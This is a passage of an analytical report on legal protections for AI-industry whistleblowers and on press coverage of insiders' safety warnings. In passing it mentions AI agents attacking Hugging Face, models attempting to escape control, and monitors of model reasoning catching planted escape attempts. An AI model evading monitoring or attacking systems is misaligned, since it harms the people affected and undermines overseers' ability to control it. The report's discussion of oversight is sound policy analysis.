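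Companies may not use a contract to stop these reports. If an employer punishes a covered employee for making one, she can sue, and she has to show only that her report contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway, the same test that applied to Trevor Murray's claim against UBS. A judge can also act before the trial, for instance by temporarily blocking a dismissal, and must consider how the case might frighten her colleagues.

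The fines are small. According to LawAI, the state can impose fines of up to $10,000 for each violation of the whistleblower rules, which is 0.002% of $500 million. A lawsuit could cost a company much more.

Legislators considered stronger versions of the bill. According to the California Legislature's analysis, an earlier draft protected any employee rather than only covered ones. Amendments removed contractors and cut the maximum penalty for breaking the bill's other rules from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly's analysis.

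The whistleblower rules are now part of California's employment law, and FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* lists them as last updated on 1 January 2026. Later that month, LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as companies publicly known to have used enough computing power to qualify. The list has probably grown since, because companies have trained larger models. But an employee may not know whether her employer qualifies, since companies don't always reveal how much computing power they use.

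### European and securities law

The European Union has made more of what AI companies do subject to law. Bommasani and colleagues report that the EU's AI Act requires developers to give regulators information, including on how they reduce risks. The Act's whistleblower provisions build on a general EU directive that protects people who report wrongdoing. Someone who believes a company has violated the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, a regulator that checks products on sale.

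The EU directive still requires an infringement, so it has the same gap as California's older law, though the gap is smaller because the AI Act forbids or regulates more conduct. LawAI mentions that the directive also protects members of a whistleblower's family, which SB 53 does not. This could matter in San Francisco, where couples often both work in AI and a company might punish one partner for what the other said.

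In the United States, the strongest existing rule against gagging contracts, SEC Rule 21F-17, concerns fraud on investors. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) recommend it as a model for AI in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. They want Congress to forbid employers from impeding, restricting or discouraging reports, including through confidentiality or non-disparagement agreements. Such a rule protects people who haven't reported anything yet, because the company breaks it by using the contract to discourage them. The whistleblowers who complained about OpenAI's contracts in 2024 went to the SEC for this kind of protection.

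That protection is still limited to securities law, so evidence that a model is dangerous is not enough.

### The proposed federal law

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced a bill in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties, including Josh Hawley and Amy Klobuchar. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would cover current and former employees and contractors, at any employer and in any job. They could report three things:

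1. a security failure that might let someone steal an advanced AI system;
2. a violation of federal law connected with AI;
3. a failure to respond properly when AI poses a "substantial and specific danger" to people's safety or health, or to national security.

The third would protect reports about lawful conduct, without SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties. The bill would require whistleblowers to believe, reasonably as well as sincerely, that they are reporting one of these problems. That is slightly stricter than Luskin's description in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, which says they would need only to act in good faith.

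They could report to a supervisor, a colleague with the power to investigate, a regulator, the US attorney general, or any member of Congress. Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, and could go to court if the department hadn't decided the case within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. No contract could take these rights away, and an employer couldn't force her into private arbitration first.

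Double back pay may be worth less than it sounds at a company that pays partly in shares. Suppose a company wrongly dismisses a researcher who earns $300,000 a year, and she gets her job back after 12 months with $600,000 in back pay. If she also lost $1 million in shares that would have vested that year, she would still be $700,000 worse off than if she had kept her job, unless a court compensated her for the shares separately. Gitau and colleagues say courts have not settled how to treat unvested equity, and they want the bill to mention it.

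They support the bill but have more objections to it. It wouldn't protect people who report violations of state AI laws, so a researcher who told a federal agency that her company had broken SB 53 might have no federal protection. It wouldn't fine companies for retaliation. It also might not protect the staff of outside assessors, who aren't employed by the lab. If METR found that a lab had misreported a test and the lab retaliated by ending METR's access, the researcher who found the problem would probably have no claim against the lab.

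The bill was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley had tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that works only if no senator objects. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* notes that by June 2025 more than 20 public interest groups had urged Congress to pass the bill.

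### One researcher under four sets of rules

A hypothetical researcher in San Francisco reads a model's written reasoning for signs of dangerous plans. She works for a large AI company that SB 53 covers. The company adopts a new design that improves the model's performance but leaves much less of its reasoning in writing. The design is legal, but she thinks the company could now miss a model's attempt to escape its control. She tells her manager in March, a regulator in May and a newspaper in July.

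Under **SB 53**, she is probably a covered employee, since her job is to watch for dangerous behaviour. Her concern is less certain to qualify, because the new design doesn't harm anyone by itself and only makes it harder to notice a model that might. She would have a stronger case if she had test results showing, say, that her team used to catch 90% of planted escape attempts and now catches 40%. She would also have to explain how an escape could lead to harm on the scale the law requires.

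If she can do that, the law protects what she tells her manager in March. She could instead use the company's anonymous channel. LawAI points out that employees may use it if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but they are protected against retaliation only if they have reasonable cause for that belief. Someone with a sincere but poorly supported fear could therefore use the channel as intended and have no protection under SB 53 if the company identified her.

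In May the law protects her again if she reports to the right authority, such as the attorney general. It doesn't protect reports to California's Office of Emergency Services about dangers that break no law, although that office receives safety incident reports from companies. Even the attorney general may not be able to do much for her, since LawAI says he has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law.

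The company can punish her for calling the newspaper in July, but still not for what she said in March and May. If it dismisses her in August, she can argue that her earlier reports contributed to the decision. The company would reply that it dismisses anyone who gives confidential information to the press. If that is true, it could probably win.

She would be in a better position if the company had promised in its published framework to keep its models' reasoning readable. Adopting the design would then violate SB 53, and she could report it without estimating casualties.

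**EU law.** Suppose instead that she works for the same company in Europe. If the design is lawful, she has no infringement of the AI Act to report, whomever she tells. She would need to connect the design with one of the company's duties under the Act, for instance by arguing that the company's account of how it reduces risks is no longer accurate.

In the San Francisco case, the SEC rule doesn't cover her talking to her manager about safety or to a reporter. It could protect her report to the SEC if the company had told investors it could reliably monitor its models and she had evidence that this claim was false. Her report would be about the false claim rather than the design.

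Her first warning would have been hard to protect even if Congress had passed the federal bill. The bill covers a failure to respond appropriately to a danger, but in March the company may not have heard about the danger yet, so it hadn't failed to respond. By May it may have done something, such as asking a colleague to review the design. Gitau and colleagues warn that an employer could point to any response, however superficial, and claim that the whistleblower has no protection. They recommend deleting the words about responding, which they say have no precedent in federal whistleblower law.

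| | She tells her manager | She tells a regulator | She tells a reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Protected if she has reasonable cause to believe there is a catastrophic danger | Protected on the same condition, if she tells the attorney general or a federal authority | Not protected |
| EU rules | Not protected if the design is lawful | Not protected if the design is lawful | Not protected if the design is lawful |
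| SEC rule | Doesn't apply | Applies only if she tells the SEC about a possible securities violation | Doesn't apply |
| Federal bill (not yet law) | Doubtful until the company has had a chance to respond | Protected if she reasonably believes the response was inadequate | Not protected |

Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects an employee once she goes to the press. Legislators can defend this limit because an official can examine a secret design without showing it to the company's rivals. SB 53 keeps employees' reports out of public records and tells the attorney general to consider trade secrets before sharing them. But this defense holds only if the official can act on what the employee reports.

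Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to protect public disclosure if other reports have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is serious and imminent. The Right to Warn signatories asked companies for something similar but did not say who would decide whether an earlier report had failed, which a judge could do under a statute.

### The researchers whom OpenAI dismissed

The hypothetical resembles the dispute over Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026. If they worked under California law, SB 53 might protect some of what they did. All three probably count as covered employees. Korbak says he spent months warning colleagues that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. If he told a manager this and could connect it to a danger on the scale the law covers, OpenAI couldn't lawfully dismiss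 him for the warning.

His messages to METR and Balesni's to Ryan Greenblatt are different, because SB 53 doesn't list outside researchers as recipients. OpenAI could accept that its staff had a right to warn their managers and still say it dismissed these two for how they communicated with outsiders.

The burden of proof could help them. If Korbak showed that his internal warnings had contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway. That would give it a strong incentive to produce the written policies and the findings about other employees that it has so far kept private.

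*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive at OpenAI who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of opposing a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her dismissal was unrelated to her concerns. She denies discriminating against anyone.

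SB 53 probably wouldn't cover a lawful product that harmed children, because the harm would have to come from a weapon, a crime an AI committed without human supervision, or a loss of control. The federal bill might cover it as a danger to public health. Under either, she would still have to show that her objections contributed to her dismissal, and Sayidali and colleagues think almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation.

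### Thirty whistleblowers

These laws are based on the assumption that fear of punishment keeps people quiet. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker offer some evidence for this from other industries. They took a random sample of cases from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. They spent 90 minutes to three hours on most cases and used interviews and news reports to answer 58 questions about each. The cases come from 15 industries, including energy and finance, and nearly three-quarters are American.

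Between 17 and 20 people (57 to 67%) suffered retaliation. Employers harassed at least eight and unjustly dismissed at least six. Four received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of about half but helped at least five.

Fear of retaliation was harder to establish. Beri and Baker found it in 13 cases, ruled it out in five, and couldn't tell in the other 12. Fear therefore discouraged reporting in at least 43% of cases and possibly as many as 83%.

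The retaliation rate among famous whistleblowers could be very different from the rate among all employees who report problems. For example, if 1,000 employees each reported a problem, managers might fix 950 of the problems and punish none of the employees who reported them. The other 50 employees might go to the newspapers, and their employers might punish 30 of them. Researchers who studied only the famous cases would then find a retaliation rate of 60%, although the rate for everyone who reported would be 3%.

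The example could also include 200 people who wanted to report a problem but kept quiet because a manager threatened them. If a threat counts as retaliation, the true rate rises to 19%, while the rate among the famous cases stays at 60%. These invented numbers illustrate why neither a company nor its critics can use the study to say how often AI employees face punishment.

Some of the other findings are more likely to apply elsewhere, because they agree with studies that don't depend on famous cases. Half of the whistleblowers made their first report to someone outside the organisation, and at least 83% made their last report to someone outside it. Earlier research also found that people turn to more independent recipients as they continue reporting. The researcher in the hypothetical does the same, and under SB 53 she loses her protection at the last step.

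### Should whistleblowers be paid?

Beri and Baker propose a government office for AI whistleblowers, with rewards similar to the SEC's, which are 10 to 30% of the penalty that results from a tip. They suggest a higher percentage for AI, unless the penalties are very large, because a researcher at a leading lab may give up an extremely well-paid career. Experiments have generally found that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing. The SEC's whistleblower programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023.

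One objection is that rewards encourage false reports. Beri and Baker reply that a false report does little damage if officials recognise it. But if officials often punished innocent companies, companies would gain less from obeying the law and might stop doing so. The office would therefore need enough staff to check its tips. The SEC's programme has had only 30 to 50 people for tens of thousands of tips a year. At its 2024 volume, that is roughly 500 to 800 tips per person.

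Another objection is that rewards might weaken people's moral motives for reporting. At least 26 of the 30 whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, and someone who would have reported a danger for free might be less willing to do so once it looked like a way to get rich. The experimental evidence on this is mixed. Beri and Baker conclude that the benefits of rewards outweigh the drawbacks, but their cases can't settle the question because only four of the 30 whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them.

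Beri and Baker also recommend some limits. A reward should be smaller than the penalty, or an employee and her company could break the law together, collect the reward and share the profit. Auditors might get less, since finding problems is already their job. Very generous rewards might also lead AI companies to fight other kinds of regulation, so Beri and Baker think governments may do better to expand a programme gradually.

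Rewards have a more basic weakness for many of the people who warn about AI. They are a share of the penalty, so if a company has broken no law, there is no reward. Even when there is a penalty, the reward may be less than the whistleblower could lose. SB 53 offers no reward, but if it paid 30% of its maximum penalty of $1 million, a whistleblower would get $300,000. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in equity when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement.

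Some of the other proposals would help even when nobody pays a penalty. Beri and Baker want people to be able to report anonymously through a lawyer or a secure website, and to get advice on whether what they have seen is a violation. They also suggest special visas for foreign whistleblowers. Gitau and colleagues point out that the federal bill doesn't explicitly stop employers from using an employee's immigration status to retaliate. A researcher who would have to leave the country if she lost her job may care more about protection from this than about a reward.

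### Official inquiries and what they produced

The California expert group is the clearest example of an official inquiry that led to a law. The state legislature cited its work in SB 53 and adopted its general idea of protecting people who report dangers as well as crimes. But the legislature left out contractors. In the group's report, Bommasani and colleagues had considered whether to protect them too, noting that this would improve accountability but cost companies more.

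Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 added to the pressure on Congress. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that senators from both parties were discussing a "duty of care" that would require AI companies to show they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Under the proposal, the commerce secretary could demand proof and send government auditors to test the companies' products. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the senator who had questioned OpenAI about Astra, were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill.

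A duty of care could help whistleblowers a lot even if the law didn't mention them. If federal law required reasonable precautions, a company that adopted a design it couldn't monitor might be breaking the law. The researcher in the hypothetical could then report a violation, and most whistleblower laws already protect such reports. Much would depend on what counts as reasonable, and Reuters could not find out how the senators meant to define it. President Trump suggested that he wouldn't sign a bill with new rules for AI.

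The same negotiations could weaken California's law. Reuters reports that one part of the proposal would stop states from enforcing their own rules on some AI risks. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a separate plan in the House of Representatives to replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Its main sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a committee hearing in November and a possible vote in December.

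SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it. If Congress replaced California's safety rules without passing Grassley's bill, a researcher might lose the right to report a company for ignoring its own framework, because ignoring it would no longer break state law. She might also lose her protection for reporting dangers that break no law, depending on how Congress worded the change. Obernolte co-sponsors the House version of Grassley's bill, so he evidently doesn't want to leave whistleblowers unprotected, but Congress could still replace California's rules without passing that bill.

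For now, SB 53 may be useful in California's investigation of OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta has accused the company of obstructing him. An OpenAI safety employee who reasonably believes that the company has broken SB 53 can take her evidence directly to him, and the law bars OpenAI from using a confidentiality agreement to stop her.

From January 2027 the attorney general must publish an annual report with anonymised information about the disclosures he has reviewed from covered employees, which should tell outsiders a little about how often people use the law. A low number of disclosures could mean that staff have few serious concerns, that they don't know about the law, or that they don't trust it to protect them.

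## How the press, the public and politicians receive insiders' warnings

SB 53 doesn't protect anyone for posting on X, so Jacob Coxon couldn't have relied on it when he announced there that he was leaving Anthropic. Axios called him a whistleblower anyway. Readers expect a whistleblower to reveal something, and much of the criticism of Coxon came from people who thought he hadn't.

### One resignation, several labels

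Most outlets used a plainer word. The Associated Press called him a researcher in a story that ABC11 carried and PBS ran as *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Fortune's headline also called him a researcher, though Nolan's first sentence called him an engineer. CBS News wrote, in a story KYMA ran as *Former AI researcher quits over safety concerns* (2026), that he had "claimed" neither company was acting responsibly. "Claimed" suggests more doubt than the AP's "said".

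Even Axios used "whistleblower" only in the headline. In the article, Mills called Coxon a researcher. The headline still had some influence, as an Indian newspaper that drew on Mills's interview also used the word in its headline (Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*).

Bommasani and colleagues explain that whistleblower laws usually protect people only if they raise certain subjects and follow an established procedure. Coxon reported no illegal act, and he posted his warning on a social network. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said that Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" on either company because he revealed no confidential information about their practices.

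Krietzberg's description is nearly right. Coxon revealed that executives who sound moderate in the press express fear in private, which outsiders could not have known. But this concerns the executives' beliefs rather than their companies' actions. "A researcher who resigned" describes him better, and he has rejected the word "whistleblower" himself. Using the word loosely could also mislead other employees into thinking that the law would protect them if they posted their concerns on X.

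Longer articles took the fear inside the labs as genuine. TIME's *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) presented the episode as a turning point, while NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) treated the fear as something to explain. Stanciuc was unusually careful about what Coxon had alleged, pointing out that he had called both companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it was under but had not called it fake.

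Mrinank Sharma got a cooler reception when he left Anthropic in February. CNN (2026) called his letter "cryptic" and noted that he referred to the company only vaguely. Anthropic thanked him for his work and pointed out that he was neither its head of safety nor in charge of its broader safeguards. The correction was fair, since he led one research team, but it also made his warning easier to discount.

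### Why Coxon's post spread so far

In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Fortune business editor Lichtenberg (2026) compares Coxon's audience with those of earlier critics. Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's post about leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million, and Sharma's had roughly one million in its first two days.

Seniority can't explain the difference, because Leike had led a major research team and Coxon was 27 and little known. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks. He put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10 to 20%. People kept citing his warning for years, but Lichtenberg thinks it had less effect than Coxon's.

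Three safety researchers who still worked at Anthropic supported Coxon. They were Evan Hubinger, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, who called his account "broadly accurate". The attack on Hugging Face had also given the public a concrete example of AI agents doing something that would be a crime if a person did it.

Lichtenberg adds that many Americans had already turned against the industry because of its data centres. He cites several polls:

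- Reuters/Ipsos found that 64% of respondents said it was not "a good thing to build data centers at a rapid rate". In the same survey, 77% worried about higher electricity prices.
- Gallup and The Economist/YouGov both found that at least 71% opposed a data centre in their own area, which was more than opposed a nuclear plant.
- Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup all found that opinion turned in February and March 2026, when a roughly even three-way split became majority opposition.

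These questions didn't cover extinction or whether people trust AI companies to tell the truth. Someone who opposes a data centre because of her electricity bill may think Coxon is talking nonsense. The polls suggest that he had an audience that already disliked the industry, but they don't show that it believed his forecast. A pollster measuring that belief would have to choose the question carefully, because more people will probably agree that extinction "worries" them than will name it when asked to list their worries.

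Lichtenberg's other explanation is what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. Suppose a reader thinks the risk is small, then sees that 50 people she respects have shared Coxon's post. She assumes they know something and shares it too. But if most of them reasoned as she did, perhaps only three or four of the 51 people who shared the post have thought about the evidence. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he is right or wrong.

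Many of the well-known people who shared the message had no special knowledge of AI. The singer Sheryl Crow urged her followers to take Coxon seriously. Cumhuriyet's *Anthropic çalışanı Coxon'un istifası, geniş yankı uyandırdı* reports that the investor Bill Ackman found the post worrying and that Alex Berenson called for a global commission on AI's risks. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on the subject, wrote in *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) that public attention to AI risk had surged. That is probably true, but people can pay attention to a claim and still reject it.

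View counts can't show whether insiders persuade people better than outsiders, because the warnings also differed in timing and wording. A proper test would give three randomly chosen groups the same text, attributed to a researcher who had just quit Anthropic for one group, a professor for another, and a campaigner for the third. If the first group became more worried than the others, the insider's position would be the likely cause.

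### The objection that the warnings lack detail

Emily Forlini, an AI reporter at Fortune, thought Coxon's post more likely to create anxiety than change. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026), she complained that he hadn't identified a project to shut down, shared any emails or screenshots, or named a leader who should resign. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", which she thought would lead to "terrible policy". Platformer made a similar complaint about the Right to Warn letter in 2024.

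The best reply to these critics is that insiders can be sued or dismissed for doing what they ask. An employee who posts internal emails breaks her confidentiality agreement, and SB 53 doesn't protect public disclosures. Within weeks of Forlini's article, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, though they deny sharing any secrets.

That reply applies better to other insiders than to Coxon, who hasn't said that confidentiality held him back. He may have had no incriminating emails to publish. Outsiders can also judge much of his complaint about the race from what the companies announce.

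Forlini also wrote that he didn't say what people should do, though he had suggested that American labs agree on a slower pace and that a temporary ban on improving models might be needed. He didn't explain how anyone would enforce either, so she was right that legislators had little to work with.

How much detail a warning needs depends on what it alleges. Someone who says a company skipped a safety test should have a document or a witness, but a person warning that nobody knows how to control superintelligent AI can point to published research, and a screenshot would add little. Forlini herself saw one advantage in Coxon's vagueness, since it might encourage colleagues who have worries but no proof.

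### The objection that the warnings are hype

*Výzkumník opustil Anthropic i celý obor AI s varováním*, an article in the Czech trade publication Computertrends, reports that critics repeatedly say such warnings serve the companies. A company can use them to stand out from its competitors, since a product that might end the world must be powerful. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and an investor might read Coxon's statement that AI would soon be able to "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight" as a sales pitch.

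But Coxon had left before any of his Anthropic equity vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher share price. Hubinger, who stayed, said that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe, a statement that seems unlikely to help advertise a company that presents itself as the responsible one.

The objection has more force against chief executives, whose warnings can make their products sound impressive even if they don't intend that. But nobody can tell from a motive whether a warning is true. Coxon insisted that the fear was "not a marketing stunt". He is probably right, but people who spend years building something can sincerely overestimate it.

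### The objection that the companies want to write the rules

Computertrends also reports the suspicion that companies stress the danger to influence regulation in their favour, which economists call regulatory capture. If a safety rule cost every AI developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on complying, while a start-up with $20 million in revenue would have to spend all of it. The large company might therefore welcome the rule.

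Legislators can write rules that avoid this problem. SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety framework only if their annual revenue is above $500 million, so the start-up in the example wouldn't have to. Some groups that don't sell AI models also support stricter rules. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, responded to Coxon's resignation with a statement titled *Concerns over AI Corporations' Safety Failures Reach Fever Pitch*.

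This objection is harder to answer when the companies agree on a slowdown among themselves. If the leading labs agree to improve their models more slowly, each can keep its position while spending less, much as members of a cartel do. *How talk in AI companies is increasingly turning to doomsday* (Irish Times, 2026) reports that the companies feared breaking antitrust law by agreeing to a pause. A government or an independent body could reduce that risk by setting the terms, but the companies would still lobby over them.

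This objection doesn't fit Coxon's own position well, because a temporary ban would have restrained both of his former employers. A policy that suits Anthropic could still be good, so legislators have to consider what the rule would do as well as who asked for it.

### The objection that they distract from present harms

Sofia Liguori, who left Google DeepMind over its military work, thinks talk of "rogue" models lets company leaders avoid responsibility for how they use AI now. Someone rejected for a job by a biased hiring tool might see a week of headlines about human extinction the same way.

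The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this worry. More than 100 experts contributed to it, with guidance from over 30 countries and international organisations. The first edition, in 2025, had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The second leaves these out and covers only "emerging risks" from the most capable systems, such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

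They gave a reasonable explanation, writing that a narrower report would complement other work, including that of a United Nations scientific panel, and that careful analysis is especially useful where uncertainty is high. Dividing the work this way does no harm if the panel does its share.

Public attention may also be less limited than the objection assumes. If Lichtenberg is right, anger about electricity bills and data centres helped Coxon's warning spread, so a present harm drew attention to a future one. Some remedies also serve both groups of critics. For example, an assessor with access to a lab's records can look for both discrimination and signs that a model is escaping control.

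Money and staff are more limited than press coverage. If a regulator assigns all ten of its inspectors to runaway AI, nobody is left to check hiring tools. The objection is therefore stronger when applied to research grants and inspectors than to headlines.

### Researchers who think the danger is small

People who doubt that AI could kill everyone also have reason to complain about the coverage. Computertrends, citing The Next Web, notes that many researchers put the chance of extinction much lower than Hubinger does, or at zero, and argue that the sudden leap in capabilities the warnings describe doesn't match how AI is progressing. But the AP story quoted no outside expert, and Mills quoted only Coxon. The critics in Forlini's article objected to his vagueness and didn't argue that the danger was small.

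This imbalance can arise even if reporters are unbiased. A researcher who becomes terrified may resign and post about it, which gives reporters a story, while one who thinks the risk is negligible keeps working and gets no coverage. Readers who judge expert opinion from resignations will therefore overestimate how worried experts are.

A sceptical researcher at Anthropic may also have reasons to keep quiet. Her chief executive and the head of alignment science both talk about catastrophe, so she would contradict her bosses if she called the danger exaggerated, although they would have little to fear from it.

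Sceptics still have powerful allies. Mark Zuckerberg could complain to a national newspaper about other labs' talk of doom, and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, could do the same in an interview. Sceptical researchers can also publish, and a reporter who doesn't call them hasn't silenced them. Leaving them out mainly harms readers, who hear about a feared risk without the best argument against it.

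### How politicians and chief executives responded

Politicians of different parties responded to Coxon within about two days. Lichtenberg reports that Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", while Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, was working on a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models. No earlier resignation had drawn such a quick response from both parties, though these statements and proposals may not lead to legislation.

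People inside the labs were already familiar with the warning. The Irish Times quotes an Anthropic employee who wrote that "Jacob took the group chat public" and called that a good thing. Employees at several companies discussed what to do at private dinners and in encrypted chats, and six people said some staff were urging senior executives to pause development until they had proper safeguards. One group of workers called itself the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff.

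Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said of Coxon, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," according to *I Agree With Jacob*, a post by the software blogger paddo (2026). Days later Amodei published his essay on slowing down, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported him. Altman told his staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rival labs. He also said he would like voluntary slowdowns to be routine until the industry had agreed on safety standards.

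The blogger thought Amodei had accepted the warning and then published "a plan to keep building". That is a little unfair, since Amodei had asked for a slower pace. But a chief executive risks very little by agreeing with a critic while he waits for his rivals to act. Altman's offer depended on other labs slowing too, and both companies were preparing to sell shares while Chinese competitors were catching up. What the executives do with their next training runs will be better evidence of how seriously they took Coxon than their statements.

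Tom's Hardware reports that Huang called Amodei's concerns a "distraction". Huang also said that if the labs' experiments had become unsafe, "we have to shut the labs down", and that companies could face civil and criminal liability for what their agents did.

Nvidia supplies most of the chips used to train these models, so a slowdown could cost it a great deal. Huang still made a serious argument that if a company's agents break into someone else's computers, prosecutors and victims can use existing laws, and nobody has to trust the company to set its own pace. But liability mostly works after the damage is done. A company can pay for a hacked website, but no court could make it compensate the victims of a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt it or kill the people who would have sued.

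President Trump invited the heads of the largest companies to the White House, then produced a document in which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, promised to "self-police". Amodei's Anthropic and Huang's Nvidia both signed it although the two men disagreed about whether there was a problem, so signing evidently didn't require them to agree on that. Self-policing also doesn't address Coxon's argument that private companies shouldn't be making these decisions alone. An employee who thinks her company is policing itself badly would still have to rely on laws such as SB 53.

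### Claims that grow in the retelling

Some accounts of insiders' warnings overstate what the insiders said. Several appeared in outlets that were otherwise fairly accurate. One example is NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?*, a list of researchers who have left the labs.

| What happened | A later version |
|---|---|
| Coxon's post had more than 100 million views, and one person can account for several | ABC11: his posts "reached more than 100 million people" |
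| Leike wrote that safety had lost out to products at OpenAI | NDTV: he said this of "frontier labs" |
| Sharma didn't explain why he was leaving Anthropic | NDTV: he resigned "after highlighting major internal friction" |
| About 1,300 people signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible | Computertrends: several thousand employees demanded a managed slowdown |

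Each change is small, and none looks deliberate, but all four make the warnings seem larger or more specific.

News outlets can also drop the source of an insider's claim when they repeat it. In August 2024, Fortune cited Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, as saying that resignations had decimated the company's safety researchers, and named several who had left. Two months later, Fortune (2024) wrote that by August it "had become clear" that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left. The magazine may have confirmed this in the meantime, but readers of the second article no longer had a former employee's name to help them judge the claim.

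A much worse example is the claim that 59 leading researchers have quit over safety, which the anonymous website DailyAIBite published in April 2026 in *59 TOP AI RESEARCHERS JUST QUIT IN DISGUST*. The site attributes the number to the *International AI Safety Report* and puts a sentence containing it in quotation marks, but gives no page number.

That report would be an unlikely source for such a count. Bengio and colleagues set out to summarise research on what AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them. They list seven notable developments since January 2025, including better performance in mathematics and more evidence of AI in cyberattacks, but not a wave of resignations. None of the chapters is about staff leaving the labs. The report is long and may mention the number in passing, but anyone who repeats it should be able to say where it appears.

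There are other reasons to distrust the site. It doesn't name the 59 researchers or explain who counts as "top". It says they left over the previous 18 months, that is, since October 2024, but its story starts with someone who left OpenAI in 2023. An 18-month count would exclude both Leike and Kokotajlo. The site also says the *International AI Safety Report* found safety benchmarks to be "falling behind", but the quotation it gives as support is about cyberattacks, and it later attributes nearly the same phrase to a Stanford report.

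A shorter list is easier to check. *Ο 27χρονος Τζέικομπ Κόξον που εγκατέλειψε την Anthropic πετώντας «βόμβες»* (Nikitas, 2026), in HuffPost Greece, lists ten people, Coxon and nine others. Such lists leave out people who aren't famous, so the true number of researchers who have left over safety could be higher than ten, or even than 59. But an invented or untraceable number harms the people it is meant to support, because a sceptic who finds that nobody can name the 59 may never read about the ten.

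### Suchir Balaji

The gravest claims concern Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher. In October 2024 he said publicly that the company had broken copyright law by training its models on other people's work. His complaint was not about AI escaping human control. He died in San Francisco the following month, aged 26. The city's medical examiner ruled his death a suicide, and the police reported no evidence of foul play.

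His parents dispute that finding and have pressed for further investigation. Others have gone further, claiming online that someone killed him to keep him quiet. They rely heavily on the timing, since he had just criticised a powerful company. But many people have criticised OpenAI, and the timing can't show how he died. Overturning the official finding would require evidence from the scene, a medical examination or a witness. Nobody has published evidence that ties OpenAI to his death.

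A grieving family has a right to question an official finding, and officials should answer as fully as they can. People with no connection to the case have less excuse for presenting a suspicion as fact, and doing so could make employees who are thinking of speaking up fear for their lives. Balaji's argument about copyright doesn't depend on how he died, and courts can decide whether it is right.
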